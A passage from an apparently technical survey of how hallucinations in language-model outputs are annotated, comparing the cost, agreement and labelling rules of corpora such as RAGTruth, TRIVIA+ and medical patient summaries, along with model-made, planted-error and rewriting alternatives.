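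Including the label also has drawbacks. Annotators have to guess what a reader will conclude, much as FaithBench's annotators had to guess what a reader would welcome. Errors of emphasis are hard to mark as spans. Under the hotel instructions, annotators mark the smallest span whose removal or replacement would correct the error, but the natural way to correct "Wake up to sea views" is to add "in two of our rooms". So one annotator might mark "sea views", another the whole sentence, and a third nothing.

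The label would probably work better if it covered only statements that are literally supported, and the terrace and similar inventions were moved to "not checkable". Annotators could also write down the false conclusion they expect a reader to draw, so that someone else could check it against the description. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2026) already describes errors in free text, because fixed formats limit which errors people can express. But the language models it tested tended to report missing details as errors even when told to check only the facts in the output. Annotators would therefore need a rule for which omissions matter, since a one-sentence highlight has to leave out nearly everything in the description.

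## The cost of expert labels: medical texts and long documents

The crowd workers who labelled the hotel highlights did so cheaply but were often wrong. More careful labelling costs more, and few papers report how much. The RAGTruth and FaithBench papers don't give a total cost.

A rough estimate for RAGTruth can start from its pay rate of $25 an hour, but it requires a guess at the time per answer. Two people labelled each of the 17,790 answers, which makes 35,580 readings. At three minutes each, these would cost

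35,580 × 3 ÷ 60 × $25 ≈ $44,000

and at five minutes each about $74,000, or between $2.50 and $4.17 per answer. The minutes are purely an assumption, and every extra minute adds nearly $15,000. The totals also leave out training, third reviews and any fee the vendor charged on top of the hourly rate.

A rough comparison with the hotel study suggests that three to five minutes is at least plausible. Each labelling of a highlight in that study cost at most about 80p, which pays for six minutes at the basic rate of £8 an hour. RAGTruth's answers are much longer than a one-sentence highlight, but its annotators could read six answers against the same source.

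### Two hundred patient summaries

Hospital patients often go home with a plain-language summary of their stay. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models could write these summaries from doctors' notes. The annotated summaries are on PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, as *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Doctors at a Boston hospital wrote 100 of the summaries, and versions of Llama 2 and GPT-4 wrote the other 100, five for each of 20 hospital stays.

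The source for each summary is the "Brief Hospital Course", an account of the stay written for other clinicians. Hegselmann and colleagues chose this section over the complete notes partly to reduce how much the annotators had to read. In the collection they drew from, the section averages 552 words, compared with 2,089 for all the notes that precede the summary. They also excluded any source longer than 4,000 characters.

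The annotators were two sixth-year German medical students who had passed their second state examination and were working in a hospital. Both also co-wrote the paper. They tried the task on two examples, then independently labelled two batches of five and discussed each batch. The records are real, with identifying details removed, and only people who have completed a course and signed an agreement may read them, which effectively rules out an open crowdsourcing site.

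The guidelines have eleven error types, nine of them for unsupported facts. The counts below are from the final labels.

| Type | Example of an error | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A collarbone fracture that the record doesn't mention | 52 | 27 |
| Procedure | A filter placed in a vein | 19 | 4 |
| Medication | A drug to take "daily", when the record gives no interval | 34 | 10 |
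| Time | A sling for "the next 6 weeks" | 35 | 2 |
| Location | A possible clot in the "right" leg, when the record gives no side | 29 | 12 |
| Number | A fracture of the "second" bone in the hand | 7 | 3 |
| Name | The name of a care home | 18 | 5 |
| Word | A drain that the record doesn't mention | 76 | 44 |
| Other | Anything that fits no other type | 1 | 0 |
| Contradicted | Aspirin at 81 mg, when the record gives 300 mg | 15 | 7 |
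| Incorrect | Permission to drive after a seizure | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 286 | 114 |

"Word" is the largest type partly because it also covers spans that combine several kinds of error. The annotators never used the "Incorrect" type, which covers statements that conflict with general medical knowledge and so concerns truth rather than support.

Only 22 of the 400 errors are labelled "contradicted", which is probably an undercount. Annotators who were unsure between two types had to choose the one listed first, and "contradicted" is tenth. One of the guidelines' examples of an unsupported condition is also a contradiction, because the summary reports no blood clots in the leg after an ultrasound found one.

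### Minutes per summary

Each student spent 30 hours labelling the doctors' summaries, or 18 minutes per summary, and 20 hours labelling the generated ones, or 12 minutes per summary. Agreeing on the final labels took another six hours for the doctors' summaries and four for the generated ones, bringing the total to 60 hours per person. The paper's introduction gives the total as 70 hours, and the training examples may account for some of the difference.

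Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the faster pace on the generated summaries to the smaller number of records, since five summaries shared each one. If checking a summary took equally long in both sets, the two averages imply about 7.5 minutes to read a record and 10.5 minutes to check each summary against it. Sharing a record therefore saves reading time, but annotators still have to check each summary, which is most of the work. Checking may have taken less time for the generated summaries, because they contained fewer errors to mark.

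Two people spent 60 hours each, which works out to 36 minutes of labour per summary. The paper gives no rate of pay. At RAGTruth's rate of $25 an hour, each summary would cost $15, and labelling all of RAGTruth at that pace would cost about $267,000. Qualified doctors would presumably charge more.

Labelling also takes more time per error as models improve. The two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 made 83 errors in 40 summaries, and GPT-4 made 31 in 60. If every generated summary took the same time to label, the students spent a combined total of about 14 minutes per Llama error and 56 minutes per GPT-4 error.

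### What the second annotator added

Both students labelled everything independently before they discussed it, and Hegselmann and colleagues counted who had found what.

| Who found the error | Doctors' summaries | Generated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the same type | 99 | 43 |
| Both, with different types | 56 | 24 |
| Only the first student | 47 | 13 |
| Only the second student | 84 | 34 |

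Both had found 54% of the final errors in the doctors' summaries and 59% in the generated ones. In each set, they had chosen the same type for 64% of these shared finds. (The paper gives 56% for the generated summaries, apparently from dividing 24 by 43 instead of 43 by 67.)

By these counts, the first student working alone would have missed about 30% of the final errors in each set, and the second 16% and 11%. Discussion also removed false alarms, which made up about 15% of the marks each student made on the doctors' summaries and 35% of the first student's marks on the generated summaries. It took only a sixth of the total time.

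Some disagreements came from gaps in the guidelines. After discussing the first 100 summaries, the students added rules for cases that had divided them. For example, a mention of an attached medication plan is unsupported if the record has no such plan, but a "low" white blood cell count is an acceptable simplification of neutropenia, a shortage of one type of white cell. Two new annotators who started with the final guidelines might agree more often.

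The F1 for overlap between the two students' spans was 0.48 for the doctors' summaries and 0.44 for the generated ones, or 0.25 and 0.27 if the error types also had to match. Krippendorff's alpha was much higher, at 0.63 and 0.83, but it compares only the number of errors each student marked in a summary, so students who marked different phrases would still agree perfectly if they marked the same number.

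### Why doctors' summaries contain unsupported facts

The doctors' summaries averaged 2.86 unsupported facts each, while GPT-4's averaged between 0.40 and 0.70, depending on its prompt. This doesn't mean that doctors make more mistakes, because a doctor who has treated the patient may include something nobody wrote down, something from another part of the notes, or a plan that changed just before the patient left. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating these facts as errors in general.

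An instruction to wear a sling for six weeks is labelled unsupported if the Brief Hospital Course gives no duration, whether a doctor or a model wrote it. The doctor probably knows how long the patient needs the sling, but a model that has seen only that section must have guessed. The true details that BBC journalists added to their summaries were labelled unsupported in much the same way. The doctors' summaries had 35 unsupported times and the models' only two, which fits the explanation that doctors add details they know from elsewhere.

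The guidelines allow medical knowledge that any doctor would have. If the record mentions a drug-coated stent, the summary may add that the patient will take two blood-thinning medicines. It may say that "Neurology" evaluated a brain-wave recording, but not that the "Neuro Epilepsy Service" did, because the name of a specific department is not general knowledge.

A model trained on doctors' summaries can learn to add similar unsupported details without having the doctor's knowledge. To test this, Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the unsupported facts in 100 doctors' summaries and fine-tuned Llama 2 on both versions. The model trained on the originals averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary, and the one trained on the cleaned texts averaged 1.55. Both left out about the same number of key facts. A drop is expected, but each average comes from only 20 summaries that varied widely,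 so the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4 was given five examples in its prompt instead, and averaged 0.70 hallucinations with original summaries, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with no examples.

### PlaceboBench

A summary of notes that run to at most 4,000 characters is easier to annotate than an answer based on the documents that many RAG systems retrieve. Blue Guardrails built PlaceboBench from 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres, and paired them with regulatory documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven language models each answered every question, producing 483 answers. People then marked the spans that the documents didn't support.

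The company says only that humans annotated the data and reviewed the annotations. It does not say whether the annotators had medical training, how often they agreed or what they cost.

A detector from Microsoft's Azure service couldn't accept sources longer than 55,000 characters, which excluded 189 of the 483 answers. The sources must therefore average at least 21,500 characters, more than five times the maximum in the patient summaries.

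The accuracy that Blue Guardrails reports for flagging every answer implies that about 45% of the answers contain a hallucination. A program that flags nothing would be right about 55% of the time, so the best competing tool, at 62.3%, was only about 7 percentage points better. The company's tool had an F1 of 0.92 for locating hallucinated claims, while the other three tools that could do this scored between 0.22 and 0.24. The two medical students scored only 0.48 against each other, although the scoring may have been stricter. As with RAGTruth++, an independent team should check the company's labels.

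### TRIVIA+: up to six votes per sentence

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by a team at Amazon, presents TRIVIA+, a corpus of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. The texts come from five existing collections and include encyclopedia articles, web pages and papers about COVID-19. Three models wrote the answers: Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model that the team couldn't name for legal reasons.

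To avoid paying people to read mostly faithful answers, the team selected questions by word overlap. The commercial model answered each question, and the team used ROUGE to score the overlap between its answer and the reference answer in the original collection. They kept only questions that scored below 0.1, on the theory that an answer sharing few words with the reference is more likely to be wrong. The other two models then answered those questions. In the finished corpus, 35% of answers are unfaithful.

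Low overlap is a weak sign of hallucination, because a long answer can be right and still share few words with a short reference. If the reference is "1863" and the model gives that year in a 30-word sentence, the word-overlap F1 is 2 ÷ 31, or 0.06. The commercial model's answers determined the selection, yet only 18% of them were unfaithful.

The filter may also have removed answers that repeat the reference with one wrong detail before annotation, because their overlap with the reference is high. The team compared answers with overlap below 0.01 to answers with overlap between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that detectors ranked answers about equally well in both groups. This doesn't show how well detectors rank answers with overlap above 0.1, which the filter removed.

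Eighteen people fluent in English labelled each sentence of the answers as "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" or "supplementary". The last label is for remarks that make no claim about the subject. For a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people voted, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two voted. The team then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement, and dropped several whose work seemed unreliable. Three people labelled each answer in the remaining two-thirds.

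An answer gets the strictest label given to any of its sentences, as in FaithBench's worst pooling. In the paper's example, an otherwise supported answer about the Battle of Gettysburg is unfaithful because one of its three sentences adds "over 50,000 casualties", a number that isn't in the source. This rule makes long answers more vulnerable to labelling mistakes. If annotators wrongly reject 5% of faithful sentences, they will reject 14% of faithful answers with three sentences and 40% of those with ten.

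Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 on the items with three independent votes. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed they were right 89% of the time. Suppose there were only two labels and people made mistakes independently. Two annotators who agreed would then be right in

0.77² ÷ (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92% of cases.

With four labels, independent mistakes would coincide even less often, so the figure would be higher. The observed 89% therefore suggests that the annotators shared some of their mistakes, which more votes can't fix.

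### Reading a long source

TRIVIA+'s sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. The sources for RAGTruth's questions average 1,300. At an assumed reading speed of 1,500 characters (about 250 words) a minute, one careful reading takes under a minute for the average RAGTruth question, about six minutes for the average TRIVIA+ source and over an hour for the longest. Half of TRIVIA+'s sources are shorter than 2,800 characters, so a minority of very long ones account for most of the reading.

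The Amazon team does not report what annotators were paid or how long they took. Its voting scheme implies an average of 2.7 to 4 readings per answer, depending on how often the first annotators disagreed. At $25 an hour and the same reading speed, reading the sources alone would cost $22,000 to $33,000, or about $7 to $10 per answer. The cost could be lower if annotators read a source once for several answers or searched it for keywords.

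Searching saves time mainly on supported claims, because an annotator can stop at the sentence that supports the claim. An annotator who suspects that a claim is baseless has to check the whole document. Someone who gives up early may mark a supported claim as "not mentioned", as the hotel workers probably did with long descriptions. The team suspects that its annotators found the task hard because the sources were long, but it doesn't break down their agreement by length, so this remains a guess.

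Detectors' F1 scores were also 0.09 to 0.23 lower on sources over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. But only 28% of answers from the longer sources contained hallucinations, compared with 40% from the shorter ones. If the test answers had the same proportions, a program that flagged every answer would have scored 0.14 lower on the longer sources. The best detector on long sources, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 0.09 lower.

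### What cheaper labels do to detectors

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* includes an experiment on this question. The team made four noisy copies of TRIVIA+'s labels, each imitating a different way of saving money or losing control of quality:

- A language model assigns all the labels.
- One or more annotators' labels replace the final ones wherever they differ, as if those people had been badly trained.
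- Individual dissenting votes, picked at random, replace the final labels, as if nobody had reviewed them.
- Random labels flip.

The paper puts the noise at 15% in every copy, but the language model agreed with the final human labels on only 74.9% of answers, which implies about 25% noise in that copy.

The table shows F1 for two detectors, Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the labels and Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written prompt and three worked examples.

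| Labels | Mistral trained on these, tested on the originals | Mistral trained on the originals, tested on these | Claude tested on these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| Language model | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.929 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Dissenting votes | 0.632 | 0.612 | 0.636 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.620 | 0.613 |

Training on noisy labels lowered Mistral's F1 by only 0.02 to 0.03. With 645 test answers, a difference that small could be due to chance, and when labels were flipped at random, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.7% to 73.2%. The paper's results section reports no significant difference between random noise and noise that depends on the answer, and the table supports this, although the introduction describes answer-dependent noise as especially harmful. Claude's score hardly changed when its three examples came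 from the noisily labelled data.

This is weaker evidence for cheap training labels than it looks, because the original labels also contain errors. If annotators were right 77% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time, so the experiment would have compared fairly noisy labels with noisier ones. A single annotator would also be wrong 23% of the time, which is more than the 15% noise that the team tested.

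Noisy labels did much more damage in the test set. When the language model supplied the test labels, Claude's F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.929, because the detector and the labels came from nearly the same prompt and probably the same model. Mistral's F1 rose by only 0.045. The gap between the two detectors grew from 0.03 on the human labels to 0.22 on the model's labels, so a developer relying on the model's labels would have overestimated both detectors and the gap between them.

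Randomly flipping test labels lowered scores instead. Claude's accuracy was 73.8%, so flipping 15% of the labels should have lowered it to 0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15 = 67%, and the measured figure was 66%. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend most of the expert time on the test set.

How to label the training set is less clear, because the team kept the number of answers fixed. With one vote per answer instead of three, the same budget would cover about three times as many answers, and the extra examples might make up for the noisier labels. Long sources also complicate the choice, because the team had to leave the longest 16% of training examples out of Mistral's fine-tuning, and those had probably cost the most to label.

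## Language models, planted errors and rewriting as alternatives

*Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of labelling 1,000 outputs at $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. At the models' prices, labelling RAGTruth's 17,790 answers once would cost between $64 and $187, or somewhat more if its sources are longer. Having two people read each answer would cost at least $44,000, by the rough estimate given earlier.

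Researchers have tried two other alternatives to human span labelling. They can plant errors in correct answers, so that they know where each error is, or have people fix answers and record the edits.

### Models that mark spans

Kasner and colleagues compared language models with skilled human annotators on three tasks: finding errors in texts written from structured data, finding errors in translations, and finding propaganda techniques. Together the models and people produced more than 40,000 annotations. Only the first task closely resembles the labelling in RAGTruth or FaithBench, because translations can contain errors of style as well as meaning, and propaganda labels don't depend on a source.

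Overall, the models agreed only moderately with the human annotators, and a manual check suggests that both were often wrong. In that check, 49.5% of the models' annotations were correct, compared with 45.3% of the human ones. The models' correct spans overlapped with the human spans by only 24%, so the human annotators seem to have missed most of the errors that the models found.

As with the hotel labels, even a flawless annotator would get a low agreement score. If all spans are equally long and match either fully or not at all, the flawless annotator's recall against the human marks is the share of those marks that are right (0.453), and precision is the share of real errors that people found. Even if people found every error, F1 couldn't exceed 0.62. If the models' correct spans are a fair sample of all errors, people found about 24% of them, and the flawless annotator's F1 is 0.31.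 Two people who made the same mistakes could easily agree with each other more than that.

A model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may have found the same real errors, or it may have made the same mistakes, flagging supported text and missing unsupported text. A model can also score below the human level because it found errors that people overlooked. Someone has to check the disputed spans against the source, as in the manual check here.

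### Comparing models with people who disagree

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) ran a newer and larger comparison on translation errors, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Stronger models might do better, because none of these was a leading model when the paper appeared in October 2026, and the researchers turned reasoning off for two of them and set it to low for GPT-OSS.

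In data covering 14 language pairs, the character-level F1 between two people's spans was 0.43, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.18 against people. When any overlap counted as a match, the scores were 0.45 for people and about 0.30 for the models. The models therefore often marked the right area but with quite different boundaries. On an older set with two language pairs, the models' character-level F1 was closer to that of people, at 0.27 to 0.39 compared with 0.43.

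Agreement was most informative where people agreed strongly. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety. The human annotators followed this rule with an alpha above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate, so their alpha with the people was negative. The models were all clearly wrong in the same way, so a majority vote among them would not have helped.

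For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human labelling agreed with each other at about chance level or below. Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that one round had a problem and that a model can flag such cases for investigation. That seems a good use for a cheap annotator, but agreement with the model doesn't show which round had the problem, since a model and a careless reader can overlook the same errors. Almaghout and colleagues also warn that when human annotators are unreliable, a model that agrees with them more than they agree with each other can't be assumed to be able to replace them.

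Having people correct a model's annotations is safer than using the model alone, but most of the saving disappears because a person has to read the text. Almaghout and colleagues cite two studies of this approach. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan reduced the budget by 24% by skipping segments that software marked as free of errors, and Riley, Deutsch and colleagues reduced annotation time by up to 12%. By contrast, the cheaper model priced at the start of this section costs less than a hundredth as much as crowd workers.

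Annotators in the first of these studies marked 1.6 spans per segment with the software's help and 0.5 without it. Some of the extra spans are probably errors that people would have missed, but others may be false alarms that they accepted because the software had suggested them. Skipping supposedly clean text risks missing errors, as with the unflagged answers in RAGTruth-Enhance.

Models also have trouble reporting where a span is. Almaghout and colleagues asked for each span's text and its position, but at least 80% of the positions didn't match the text, so they searched for the quoted words and used the first match. If a translation contains "bank" three times and only the third is wrong, this method marks the first.

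### Errors planted at a known position

Kovács and colleagues avoided the search by starting with a correct answer and changing part of it. The RAGTruth score of the detector they trained this way was given earlier. Its training data includes new examples drawn from program code, software tool output, research papers, software projects' README files and Wikipedia pages. There are 74,285 new examples, including those for development and testing, and half contain a planted error.

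A language model that plants errors receives the correct answer, its source and a type of error to create. It returns a short piece of the answer and a replacement for it, and a program makes the substitution and records the position. In one example, the model changed a function's name in a line of code to "set_active_device", and only those 17 characters are marked as hallucinated.

The program discards an attempt if the original words occur more than once in the answer, if the replacement changes nothing, or if the replacement covers too much of the answer. It also rejects attempts that contain giveaway words such as "incorrect", or invented names that already exist in the source. About half of the attempts on code passed.

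Code in a correct answer may call a function from another file, and a detector given only one file can't distinguish that function from an invented one. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the definitions of such functions to the source, along with documentation for outside software libraries.

They then reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, the flagged cases received a second, blind judgement, and the researchers made the final decisions. They removed 23 examples, dropped 23 invalid spans and tightened the boundaries of 235 others. The remaining set has about 1,000 hallucinated examples with just under two spans each, so they tightened roughly one span in eight.

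That is a lot for boundaries that are supposed to be exact by construction. The method records exactly where the text changed, but the change can be larger than the error. If the model replaces "opened in 1998" with "opened in 1989", the recorded span has 14 characters, although only the four-digit year is wrong. An annotator who marked just the year would have an F1 of 0.44 against that span. Only the code test set had this review. The training labels and the other new test labels depend on automatic checks.

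The table compares how well the detector and GPT-OSS-120B located errors in each kind of source. GPT-OSS-120B was given a prompt but was not trained on these examples.

| Source | Origin of the errors | Trained detector, span F1 | GPT-OSS-120B, span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| README files | Planted | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia pages | Planted | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| Research papers | Planted | 0.749 | 0.602 |
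| Tool output | Planted | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Code | Planted | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.574 | – |

Code is hard partly because "supported by the source" means something different there. A developer who asks for a bug fix wants lines that aren't in the source yet. Kovács and colleagues count an addition as unsupported if the request doesn't call for it, and a name as invented if neither the project nor its libraries contain it. General-purpose models often flagged correct code just because it was new.

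### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The trained detector scores much higher on planted errors in ordinary documents than on RAGTruth's natural errors. This is probably partly because the same model and prompt produced the errors in its training and test data, so it could learn their patterns. But GPT-OSS-120B scored about 0.66 on READMEs and Wikipedia without such training, while the much stronger GPT-5 scored only 0.43 on RAGTruth in tests by Dong and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and RAGTruth's labels are less complete, but it suggests that planted errors in documents are easier to locate.

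This is likely because the prompt for most sources requires an error that a reader can detect from the source alone, and limits the changes to less than 30% of the answer. This produces clear, compact errors, such as a wrong date or name. It should rarely produce the errors that human annotators disagree about, such as the unsupported generalizations marked in RAGTruth-Enhance. Errors that depend on the answer as a whole, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow, are also hard to create by swapping a few words.

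A detector trained on a narrow set of planted errors can miss other kinds, as FactCC did when it barely detected FRANK's discourse errors. Kovács and colleagues plant a wider range, with three main categories and 13 subcategories, but they still chose that range themselves. About half of the examples in their test sets are hallucinated, also by design, and they warn against treating this as a real-world rate.

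The labels also treat everything outside the planted span as correct. This is fairly safe for code, because the correct answers are fixes from real software projects. For the other four sources, a language model wrote the "correct" answers from the evidence after being told to invent nothing. RAGTruth's prompts for questions gave similar instructions, and the models still hallucinated. Any natural hallucination in the model-written "correct" answers is therefore labelled as correct, which trains a detector to accept the kind of error it is meant to catch.

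One could measure how much this matters by training a detector only on planted errors and testing it on human-labelled natural ones. The 0.574 on RAGTruth doesn't measure this, because the training data included RAGTruth's training examples.

Planted errors are still useful for tests that need a known answer. For example, they can show whether a detector finds a wrong version number in a long log file, without relying on an annotator to have found it first.

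### Correcting the answer instead of marking it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, had people correct answers in a word processor that tracked changes, and counted any deleted text as a hallucination. They reasoned that span annotators skim, overlook small mistakes, and differ over whether to mark a noun, a phrase or a sentence, while someone who has to produce a correct text should read more carefully.

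The 150 answers were in Chinese and came from Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual corpus that already had span labels. Its questions can be answered from Wikipedia, but the models answered them without seeing the pages. There was therefore no source to compare an answer with, so both sets of annotators judged whether it was true.

Forty people each corrected 15 answers, and every answer had four corrections. Half of the participants checked facts with Google and half with GPT-4o. Each person took an average of 61 minutes, or about four minutes per answer, and earned 40 yuan (about $5.50), which is 37 cents per correction and $1.47 per answer.

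The choice of tool did not significantly affect how long participants took or how much they deleted. Participants without a computer science background deleted about a quarter more than those with one. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because many questions concerned history or art, which most of the participants without that background knew better.

The table shows the average number of tokens (the small units into which software divides text) counted as hallucinated per answer, by how many annotators had to agree.

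| Required agreement | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |

The number of annotators can explain only part of the fivefold difference at 100% agreement. The rewriting study had four people per answer and Mu-SHROOM had up to six, and six people are less often unanimous. If each person independently had an 80% chance of marking a token, all four would mark it 41% of the time and all six 26% of the time. At 50% agreement, rewriting still gives 38% more hallucinated text.

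Rewriting an answer can remove text that depends on an error as well as the error itself, so more deleted text doesn't necessarily mean more errors found. One answer claimed that the director David Sandberg's first film was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, and added that this film had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant replaced the title and the year, then deleted the sentence about the prize. The film did win the Palme d'Or, so a span annotator could reasonably leave that sentence unmarked, but it had to be removed once the title changed to *Lights Out*. Text that depended on the error made up most of what was deleted from this answer.

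Agreement on individual tokens, uncorrected for chance, was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking spans. The second figure is oddly low, because coin flips would give 0.5. Agreement can fall below that if some annotators mark whole sentences and others only a word or two, which is the inconsistency that Liu and colleagues set out to fix. The 0.756 is less impressive if participants deleted most of each answer, because chance agreement would then be higher. If everyone deleted three-quarters of the tokens, for example, chance agreement would be 0.625 and kappa only 0.35.

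Besides using different methods, the two groups consisted of different people with different tools. The span annotators could consult only Wikipedia, whereas the rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o. A fair test of the methods would give both groups the same tools and assign annotators to them at random.

Rewriting could work for judgements of support too. Annotators would correct an answer until the source supported every claim, much as Hegselmann and colleagues did with the doctors' summaries. The corrected answers would also be useful for training.

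Rewriting wouldn't settle where an error is. An editor could correct the advice to have an ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" by changing the weeks or by changing "best" to "good", and the two edits delete different words. Some corrections, like the one for the hotel's sea views, only add words, so counting deletions would miss the error. Liu and colleagues looked for corrections made only by insertion and found no clear cases, but their answers mostly contained wrong facts, not misleading emphasis.

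### Labels for truth and labels for support

Automatic labels can also fail because they measure something other than what the researchers intended. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 900 short answers that people had labelled for truth. One annotator labelled all 900, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 90.3% of those 300, with a kappa of 0.808.

Each answer came with a short reference answer, often only a word or two, and the human annotators accepted true details that were missing from the reference. The table gives kappa against the human labels, separately for each model that wrote answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each appear twice, once prompted to judge support in the reference and once prompted to judge truth.

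| Label source | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked about support | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about truth | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about support | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about truth | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| Model that tests whether the reference implies the answer | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 |

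When asked about truth, the best models agreed with the two annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. This is better evidence for model-made labels than the translation results, because the annotators were consistent. However, they could use AI tools to help check facts, which may have moved their labels towards the models'. The labels also cover whole answers, so they don't show whether a model would mark the right words.

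When asked to judge support, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 that the human annotator had accepted. Its labels are a very poor measure of truth, but it may have followed its instructions correctly, since a reference of one or two words supports almost nothing in a longer answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same prompt, which told it not to use outside knowledge, yet its labels matched the human judgements of truth fairly well. It may have used outside knowledge to accept true details that were missing from the reference.

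The ranking of the two could therefore reverse for a corpus of answers generated from retrieved documents, because a model that accepts true but unsupported details would mislabel answers that contain them. Valjakka and colleagues leave a comparison with human labels of support to future work.

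## The same answer under each corpus's rules

The differences between the corpora are easiest to see on a single answer. The restaurant, the record and the answer below are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | The Crooked Ladle |
| City | Lisbon, Portugal |
| Opened | 2009 |
| Outdoor seating | No |
| Parking | null |
| Awards | Third prize for its fish soup at a street fair, 2015 |
| Customer reviews (1) | "The waiter was friendly and quick." |

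A model given this record describes the restaurant as follows: "The Crooked Ladle opened in 2006. It has no parking. Customers praise its service. It is in the capital of Portugal. The kitchen serves award-winning food."

Each statement is a separate sentence, so for now it doesn't matter whether a scheme labels sentences or spans. The table gives the label that each corpus's written rules seem to require if a web search for the restaurant finds nothing. A question mark means the rules give no clear answer. The last column uses the definitions from the 2025 hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, which has the same three error types as HotelCheckSpan.

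| Statement | FRANK | RAGTruth | FaithBench | VeriGray | HotelCheckSpan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 2006 | Circumstance | Evident conflict | Unwanted, intrinsic | Contradicting | Incorrect |
| No parking | Out of article (?) | Evident baseless, "due_to_null" | Unwanted, extrinsic (?) | Fabricated (?) | Not checkable (?) |
| Customers praise its service | Entity, out of article or no error (?) | Subtle baseless | Unwanted or benign (?) | Fabricated | Misleading |
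| In the capital of Portugal | Out of article | Baseless, "implicit_true", but evident or subtle (?) | Benign | Out-dependent | Not checkable |
| Award-winning food | No error | Subtle conflict or no error (?) | Questionable or consistent (?) | Supported | Misleading |

The wrong year is the only straightforward case. The record gives a different year, so the statement is an error under all five schemes, and their labels for it differ only in name.

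**No parking.** RAGTruth is the only one of the five corpora with data records among its sources, and the only one with a rule for empty fields. Niu and colleagues treated null as unknown, which makes the statement baseless. Annotators using the other schemes would also reject it if they read null as unknown, but would find no error if they took null to mean "none". The record has "No" for outdoor seating, which suggests that null means "unknown" rather than "none". Under VeriGray's rules, an annotator who found both readings plausible would choose "ambiguous". FaithBench's rules are also hard to apply here, because an extrinsic error must be untrue and nobody can tell whether this restaurant has parking.

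**Customers praise its service.** The answer generalizes to customers as a whole from the only review in the record. This falls under RAGTruth's "subtle baseless information", which includes inferred insights and sentiments. Unsupported generalizations were the largest group of spans that Yu and colleagues later added, so the original annotators may have left many such statements unmarked.

Under VeriGray's definitions, the statement is fabricated because neither the record nor the web supports it. This label also fits the prompt in which Ding and colleagues told detectors to consider "fabricated" if any part of a sentence is stronger or more certain than the document.

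FaithBench's instructions contain two similar examples with different labels. "No birds can fly", written from a passage about penguins, is labelled unwanted. "The University of Mississippi has a diverse student body", written from figures on where its students come from, is labelled benign because a reader could reasonably infer it. The restaurant statement is somewhere between the two. A FRANK annotator could treat "customers" as the wrong participant, decide that the record lacks the information, or accept the sentence as a fair summary.

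The hotel study's rules allow promotional phrases, but this sentence reports what people said, so it can be wrong. The label "Misleading" fits because the answer changes the apparent meaning of a real review.

**"In the capital of Portugal"** is true, but the record doesn't mention it. The FRANK and hotel definitions consider only whether the source contains the information, so they make it a hallucination. RAGTruth's rules do too, with a flag for statements that may be true. It is less clear whether RAGTruth would class it as "subtle" or "evident" baseless information, because "subtle" excludes explicit facts and "evident" is meant for invented details. A FaithBench annotator would call it benign, and a VeriGray annotator could cite an encyclopedia and choose "out-dependent".

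Annotators following the hotel instructions need outside knowledge to reject the highlight about Schiphol Airport, but the instructions don't mention using it to accept a statement.

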